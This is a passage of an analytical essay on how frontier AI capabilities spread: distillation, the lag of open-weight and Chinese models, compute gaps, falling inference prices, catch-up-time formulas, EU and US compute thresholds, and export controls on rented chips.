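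These measures show signs of working. In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that safeguards against distillation had slowed Z.ai and Moonshot. New US limits on overseas computing took effect the same month, so the two causes are hard to separate. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested telling them apart by which models are delayed. He expects the loss of distillation to delay updates to existing models first, because those depend on later stages of training, and the loss of computing power to delay the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

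The defences still leave large gaps. Developers can buy records of other people's conversations with a model, and the model's owner can't easily tell an honest customer from one whose conversations will later be sold. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) calls this route elusive. It also cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model.

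That example points to a teacher that American labs can't withdraw. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can collect its outputs without an account, and can see the full probabilities that the original form of distillation needs. A small developer shut out of Claude or GPT could learn from the best open-weight model, but would inherit that model's lag behind the frontier. Even this route depends on decisions by larger developers and governments. According to Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models*, Beijing was considering last summer whether to limit foreign access to the leading Chinese models.

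## How far capable models have spread

Many people can now use capable AI models, but far fewer can train them. At least seven developers have trained a model close to the frontier. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run a model a few months behind it, and the price of renting a model with a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Whether each trend counts as catching up depends heavily on how you measure it.

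### Developers near the frontier

In Epoch AI's Capabilities Index data up to late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159 points, and Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta each had a model within five points of it. At least three Chinese developers, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, had models within ten points. These counts are approximate because the confidence interval for a single model spans about 11 points. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier.

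None of the seven developers is small. Even Z.ai, which had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, was worth $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 and $65 billion by July, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A company with that valuation can raise far more money than a developer with a fixed budget.

The next table compares some of these developers' models, using Epoch AI's estimates. It labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

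| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the compute. It also slightly outscored Grok 4, which used 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. At the price of 10^18 FLOP per dollar used earlier, Kimi K2.5's final training run cost about $6 million, which many companies could afford. But that figure excludes the cost of Moonshot's experiments and of any training on other models' outputs.

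The ratio of the leaders' compute to these developers' seems to have grown a little. The updated DeepSeek-R1 took about an eighth of the compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of GPT-5's. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute had grown, though not dramatically, and guessed that the gap in the companies' total compute had changed little. Comparing Kimi K2.5 with Grok 4 would suggest a much larger gap, but the essay describes Grok 4 as inefficient for its size. Newer open-weight models may have reduced the ratio. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, was the largest so far, with 2.8 trillion parameters.

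When large and small developers increase their spending at the same rate, the dollar gap between them still widens. If one lab spends $100 million and another $10 million, and both triple their spending, the gap grows from $90 million to $270 million.

### How many months open-weight models are behind

Researchers measure an open-weight model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index that the company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

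Other estimates range from three to seven months. The table includes results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*) and from the nonprofit Mozilla, as reported by Tom's Hardware (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Two of Epoch AI's results come from the summaries on its *Open-weight models* page.

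| Published | What the test measures | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber skills | AISI | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Length of task | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber skills | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
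| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Raschka | 3 months |

These numbers best fit a roughly constant lag. Epoch AI found that the lag on its index grew from three months to four, while AISI found that the lag in cyber skills shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Both changes are smaller than the differences between tests.

The choice of tests can change the measured lag by half a year. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests chosen in advance, some of them not public, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On DeepSeek's own selection of tests, it matched models only two months old. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, where both scored close to 100%, so those tests alone would suggest that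 it had caught up. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, however, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Open-weight models also fall further behind the frontier between releases simply because time passes. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind 29 days later. Estimates made on the day of a release therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

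A gap in points can look larger than the same gap in months. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported came with an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. One likely reason is that the best score rises in jumps. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score just under 152, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Kimi K2.6 was 6 points behind the best closed model, and the gap grew to 8 three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

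Mozilla's estimate is the clearest case for convergence. Mozilla found that the length of task open-weight models can finish doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year. But 5.5 months is slow compared with the tenfold yearly growth reported for closed models earlier in 2026, which means a doubling every 3.6 months. METR has few very long tasks, which could also exaggerate the convergence. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

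### Downloading a model and being able to run it

A model's weights aren't much use without the hardware to run them. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that on the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it. For people with a good home computer, the lag is longer than four months. In August 2025, Epoch AI put it at up to a year.

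The lag also depends on which well-funded developers publish their weights. Meta's chief executive wrote an essay in favour of open models in 2024, but the company withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026. Baidu moved from closed to open models after the success of DeepSeek-R1, while Alibaba has recently shown signs of releasing fewer open models. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model tomorrow, the lag would fall to almost nothing, but training such a model would cost as much as before.

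### Chinese and American developers

Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models overlaps with the gap between China and the United States, though the national comparison also includes closed Chinese models. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14. More recently, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the overall performance of an American model released six months earlier and the cyber skills of one released four months earlier.

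Those figures suggest a constant or slightly shrinking lag, but the gap in capability can still grow if progress speeds up. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz estimated that the model was about six months behind, a shorter lag than before, but noted that each month now contains more progress. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year on the Capabilities Index, and at that pace a seven-month lag is a gap of 3.5 points. Since reasoning models appeared, the pace has been 14 points a year, which makes a four-month lag a gap of 4.7 points.

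The results on CAISI's scale give the same impression, and Brand and Lambert (2026) describe them in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* as a widening gap. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

Other measures suggest that the gap has almost disappeared. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. The tests were run by Arena, which ranks models by asking people to choose between their answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a difference of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in Arena's general ranking in March, 1,503 points against 1,464. The percentage means little because these ratings, like those in chess, have no natural zero. A 39-point difference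 means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. People might not notice a difference in ability that doesn't affect the questions they ask.

On difficult cyber tasks, Kimi K3 was much further behind. AISI and CAISI tested how far it could turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32%, compared with 76% for the leading American models. The American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any code, in 20 of 41 tasks, but Kimi K3 never did. The institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the test, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so the gap may be smaller for someone planning an attack.

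The compute gap is larger and harder to measure. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that the United States had about 16 times as much compute for training as China, although the best Chinese models were about 6.5 months behind, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Heffernan adds that, by the institute's analysis, a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation erases about half of that lead.

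A simple formula connects the two gaps. If the leader's effective compute grows G-fold a year and is now R times the follower's, the follower needs

lag in years = ln R ÷ ln G

to reach the leader's present level, if it grows at the same rate. With G = 14, the rate in the meek-models paper, a 16-fold gap gives a lag of 12.6 months, close to the institute's 13. A lag of 6.5 months corresponds to a gap in effective compute of only about fourfold. Chinese developers would then be getting nearly four times as much out of each operation. Distillation could explain this, but so could better methods, or American labs that spread their compute over more projects.

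The formula also shows that the gap in compute can widen while the lag stays constant. If G rose from 14 to 50, a lag of 6.5 months would correspond to a gap of about eightfold instead of fourfold. Fivefold growth in training compute, combined with Epoch AI's guess of tenfold for algorithms and data, would give a G of 50. The gap in ordinary compute could widen further if followers kept finding ways to get more from each operation.

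The institute expects China's total AI compute to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips to 8.8 million in 2027. The starting figure is uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used two different methods to estimate about 2.8 million, and claimed accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. But if China's compute doubles in a year while Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold and OpenAI's grows threefold, the leading American labs will probably pull further ahead.

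Individual data centres differ by a similar factor. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s and should reach 141,000 in early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, has 14 times Horinger's capacity. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI expects this gap to narrow but not close this decade.

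The gap between American and Chinese companies is changing differently in spending and in chips. Heffernan cites projections that the largest American technology companies will invest $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, and the largest Chinese ones $102 billion. Both totals are growing by roughly 80% a year, so the ratio is stable while the difference in dollars widens. For chips, Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-speed memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from almost threefold to ninefold, so memory alone overstates how quickly China is catching up.

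### The price of a given score

The price of renting AI has fallen more clearly than any of these gaps. In September 2026, Epoch AI published *The plunging price of thought*, which Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The researchers took five tests covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. For each, they found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over the past three years, counting the full cost of answering a question rather than the price per token.

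The price of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter on average, or about 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics tests and 7- to 10-fold on the game puzzles. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

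The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. It falls 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year), slowing to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge extra for it before competitors arrive, which would mean that part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins.

Developers can also train their models to do well on particular tests. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that some tests had randomised elements to make this harder, and that the price of a given score fell faster on the tests without them. The decline hasn't been smooth either. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the price barely moved for about a year and then dropped sharply in mid-2026.

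A fraction of a cent is the price of getting an answer from GPT-5.6 Luna, and it doesn't show how much OpenAI spent to train the model.

Halving a model's size and training it on four times as much data doubles the compute needed to train it but halves the compute needed to run it. Developers have made this trade on a large scale, spending more on training partly to make their models cheaper to run. By August 2025, Epoch AI had found that the ratio of training data to parameters in open-weight models had grown about threefold a year since 2022, and that recent models used about 20 times the ratio that the 2022 Chinchilla study recommended for efficient training.

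Some causes of the falling price also make training cheaper. One is hardware, whose performance per dollar rises by a factor of 1.49 each year. The remaining price fall of nearly ninefold a year has other causes, such as smaller models, better algorithms and data, shorter answers and lower margins. Better algorithms and data should also reduce training costs, but the price series doesn't show how much they contributed. The trend is consistent with a rapid fall in the cost of training a given model, but it doesn't measure that cost directly.

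Access is clearly getting easier for users who need only a fixed level of performance. This may not be true for users who always want the newest model, because the cost of running the best models on a whole set of tests stayed flat or rose in the earlier data from Gundlach and colleagues.

### American companies and Chinese models

Some American companies now build products on Chinese open-weight models. On November 20, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two U.S. House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and DoorDash runs several families of Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on Kimi K2.5. The companies gave cost, performance and flexibility as their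 reasons. The chairs want Congress to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and the sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

How widely open-weight models are used depends on the measure. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that in August, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines. But OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, since only 6.4% of the AI-buying businesses in Ramp's data used platforms that offer open-weight models. Even on OpenRouter, closed models took 96% of revenue between May and September 2025. That share might be lower now, but a developer can clearly gain a large share of tokens while earning very little.

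The price advantage of Chinese models varies just as much. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to the committee chairs. In AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per solved task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. But when CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Much of the apparent saving comes from comparing Chinese models with expensive American ones.

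Adoption could also reverse. SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, bought Cursor in August, and Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

The wide use of these models shows that developers can afford to adapt a finished model, but it doesn't show that they could afford to train one from scratch. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models on the model-sharing website Hugging Face that are derived from Alibaba's Qwen series. Even Cursor, which SpaceX bought at a valuation of $60 billion, started from Moonshot's model instead of training its own.

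Garbarino and Moolenaar found that no American open-weight model could compete on price and performance, and proposed a national programme with public computing power to create one. Eleven days later, Amazon, one of the richest companies in the world, published the weights of Ergo, which is now the strongest American open-weight model.

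## How long a new capability stays with the largest labs

Because training keeps getting cheaper, a small developer can eventually match a model that only the largest labs can train today. How long this takes matters most for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, because governments and companies can use the time to prepare.

### The catch-up time

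Suppose a frontier lab spends k times as much on its largest training run as a fixed-budget developer can afford. The developer starts with 1/k of the lab's effective compute. If training efficiency grows g-fold a year, then after t years the developer has g^t/k of the amount the lab started with. It reaches today's frontier when g^t = k, so

t = ln k ÷ ln g

The table takes Grok 4's cost of about $500 million as the frontier budget.

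| Small developer's budget | k | Wait at g = 1.9 | Wait at g = 3.9 | Wait at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10 | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| $5 million | 100 | 7.2 years | 3.4 years | 2 years |
| $500,000 | 1,000 | 10.8 years | 5.1 years | 3 years |
| $5,000 | 100,000 | 17.9 years | 8.5 years | 5 years |

Growth of 10-fold a year is between the 3.9-fold that Gundlach and colleagues assume and the roughly 15-fold that Epoch AI's best guesses imply. The 1.9-fold rate combines hardware growth of 1.4-fold a year with a gain from algorithms of only 20-fold a decade, the estimate for very small runs of about 10^16 FLOP. A budget of $500,000 buys about 50 million times as much compute, so 11 years is probably too long for a developer with that budget.

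The wait depends more on how fast efficiency grows than on the gap in budgets. When the budget ratio k is 1,000, a tenfold error in it changes the wait by only a third. Combining Epoch AI's 80% interval for efficiency gains from algorithms and data with its estimate for hardware gives a wait of 1.6 to 6.3 years. The wait depends on the gains the small developer actually gets, so it is longer if labs keep methods secret or if the methods work only in large training runs.

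The formula gives the wait for capabilities at today's frontier. If frontier spending grows 3.5-fold in a year, k rises from 1,000 to 3,500. At g = 3.9, a capability that first appears at the end of that year will take about six years to reach the same developer, compared with about five for one that appears today.

The wait is shorter if the small developer's budget grows. If the budget grows by a factor of h each year, the formula becomes t = ln k ÷ ln(g × h). With k at 1,000, doubling the budget every year cuts the wait from 5.1 years to 3.4 if g is 3.9, and from 10.8 years to 5.2 if g is 1.9.

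Instead of waiting until they can afford the training run, most small developers can use a comparable model once a richer company publishes its weights, which has recently taken about three to seven months. Budgets alone would suggest a longer wait, since a company with a tenth of the frontier budget, growing as fast as the frontier, would be about ten months behind at the rates of Gundlach and colleagues. Distillation may explain part of the difference. But the short wait depends on a few companies choosing to publish, and without new releases small developers would again be years behind.

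### When crossing a threshold is enough

A developer that reaches today's frontier in five years will be well behind the frontier of that time, but its model could still be dangerous. Fogelson and colleagues give examples in which most of the harm may become possible once a model crosses a fixed threshold, even if much better models exist. These include automating a phishing campaign and guiding a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon.

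Other dangers depend more on the size of the lead. An attacker with a better model may be able to hit more targets, exploit flaws faster or adapt to active defenders.

Some dangerous capabilities may not start with the largest labs. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown note that an early version of the protein predictor AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, that training run would cost $100. With a specialised biological model of that size, there might be no time to act before other developers catch up.

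A lab may also fail to notice what its model can do until after the release. The time to prepare is then shorter than the formula suggests, because nobody starts preparing when the capability first appears.

### Using the time

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period". Since large labs usually reach a capability first, governments can start by overseeing a few companies. Regulators can require tests for dangerous capabilities, monitor large deployments and intervene when a model causes harm. Cloud providers can check who their customers are and look for suspicious activity.

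The test results can then help everyone else prepare. If a lab finds that its model can help design a pathogen, governments could tighten controls on laboratory equipment and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Heim and Pilz add that governments may sometimes want to limit irresponsible developers' access to compute to gain more time to prepare.

Leading labs can also use their models for defence, such as by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even with a small lead in performance, a large lab can run many more copies of its model. Anthropic has tried something like this with Claude Mythos, which it limited to vetted partners, partly to give cybersecurity systems time to adapt, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026). If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind in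 cyber skills, defenders have only that long to prepare. Legislation takes longer. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but the European Commission couldn't fine the developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

Gundlach and colleagues' "governance window" concerns how long the large developers stay ahead overall, not how long one capability takes to spread. They argue that trusted organisations could use those years to gain experience with powerful models and design safety procedures, but warn that the same lead lets small groups accumulate power.

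Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a safety-minded organisation could gain more time for research by investing heavily. This would give the lab longer to study a dangerous model, but it would not delay the capability's spread to others. Under the catch-up formula with g = 3.9, a tenfold larger training run extends the lead over a fixed-budget developer by 1.7 years, entirely because the frontier lab reaches the capability sooner. The date when the small developer reaches it depends on that developer's own budget and on efficiency, not on the frontier lab's spending. If the investment also speeds up progress that others can use, the capability spreads sooner.

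Pilz and colleagues expect a joint pause by leading developers to work only while few others can train comparable models. If the leaders stopped for a year and efficiency kept growing, a developer five years behind would be only four years behind when the leaders resumed. A long pause would therefore need global coordination and strict oversight of compute.

### Domains that favour attack

Pilz and colleagues doubt that defenders in biotechnology could rely on having a better model than attackers. Even a very capable protein predictor might not make it easy to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. An attacker needs only one agent that works, while the defender has to develop, test and manufacture a treatment and get it to patients. Software seems easier to defend, since a company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to all its users, though some will install it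 late or never.

Fogelson and colleagues add that attackers and defenders may need different abilities. One model might be better at finding flaws and another at repairing them, so knowing that a capability will spread isn't enough to tell which side will benefit. Defence can also require access to private messages or sensitive networks, which creates new risks, and a lab can't safely use a model for defence if it can't control it.

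These objections weaken the hope that leading labs can protect everyone else after a capability has spread, but they don't undermine the case for early oversight. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of capabilities that give attackers a large advantage over defenders. Compute is an obvious thing to restrict because large training runs need a lot of specialised hardware.

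### Legal thresholds in FLOP

Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model then counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover. Amendments in July delayed other parts of the Act but left the obligations for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

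The best-known American threshold for training compute is 10^26 operations. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least that many (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025). The Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, still uses the 10^26 threshold.

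Cheaper hardware undermines a fixed compute threshold by bringing more developers above it. At the price used earlier, reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year, it will cost less than $2 million in five years. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

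Better algorithms and data let developers train equally capable models with compute below the threshold. If these improvements cut the compute needed 2.8-fold a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^24 in a little over two years. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 is above the EU threshold and that Kimi K2.5, a much more capable model, is below it. GPT-5 would fall below the American threshold.

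Whether to raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to single out the few leading developers should rise with frontier compute, which currently grows about fivefold a year. But one meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall each year as algorithms and data improve, so the two purposes need separate thresholds.

The Commission prioritized a review of the threshold for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but Bertuzzi found in April that it hadn't committed to an update. The Act also lets the Commission classify even a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its capabilities. That seems a better approach for dangerous capabilities, provided regulators hear about the model and can test it in time.

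Gundlach and colleagues conclude that governments must either monitor far more systems or regulate something other than compute, such as data, algorithms or research breakthroughs. Published algorithms would be particularly hard to control.

### Export controls as a delay or a lasting limit

Export controls restrict a rival's compute directly. If they reduce it once by a factor of c, and the rival's effective compute then keeps growing G-fold a year, they delay the rival by a fixed ln c ÷ ln G years. If they also slow that growth, the rival falls further behind every year.

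Fogelson and colleagues apply their theorems to export controls. When a performance measure has a ceiling, controls only delay a country whose effective compute keeps growing exponentially, but they can sustain a gap when performance is unbounded. A government that fears one particular weapon can therefore only delay a rival from getting it, while one that wants the stronger cyber force may gain a lasting advantage.

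Supporters of controls can also point out that a country that distils or steals a model still needs chips to run it for millions of users. But controls also encourage the restricted country to make its own chips. Geopolitical Monitor argues that they delay a Chinese AI industry built on domestic hardware but also make one inevitable, though it describes serious problems in producing the memory that such chips need. In VOA's report, the consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

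American policy on chip exports to China has changed direction over time. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May 2026 that Chinese companies could also legally rent chips they weren't allowed to import, even in data centres inside the United States.

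### The November rule on rented chips

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals abroad. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s. Operators that already provide this much have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about seven and a half months to complete a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, so the limit is low enough to obstruct frontier training.

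ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use to train frontier models. These figures are rough, since ChinaTalk estimated in April that the share of all compute was more than a third. Losing the rented chips would cut China's frontier training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that compute otherwise doubled every year, the loss would set China back about seven months, close to the six in the title.

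The delay in capability should be shorter. If algorithms also improve 2.8-fold a year, effective compute grows 5.6-fold, and the same loss of compute sets Chinese labs back only about three months. This assumes they can keep improving their algorithms with fewer chips for experiments, which may be optimistic. ChinaTalk also expects a smaller gap in capability than in compute, because followers can copy and distil.

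The rule may leave much of the rented compute available to Chinese customers. It doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* warns that these customers could move from Malaysia to Virginia. It also exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, and a customer that is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, provides 69% of the revenue of the company that runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the Commerce Department has legal authority for every part of the rule, because the department had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export regulations.

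Earlier controls didn't stop Moonshot from using advanced chips. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* cites a report that the company trained Kimi K3 partly on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, combining capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single provider had enough.

The new rule could hurt Moonshot more, because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about the middle of 2027. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, so a complete loss is the worst case.

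If Moonshot loses six months once and then returns to its old pace, it will stay about six months further behind than it would have been. If each generation takes twice as long and brings the same improvement as before, it will lose another six months every year. One late model won't be enough to tell whether Moonshot faces a one-time delay or a lasting limit.

Either outcome would also affect people who don't rent chips. Moonshot makes the best open-weight model, and the best American one is about three months behind it. If Moonshot slows down and nobody replaces it, new capabilities will stay with the largest labs for longer.
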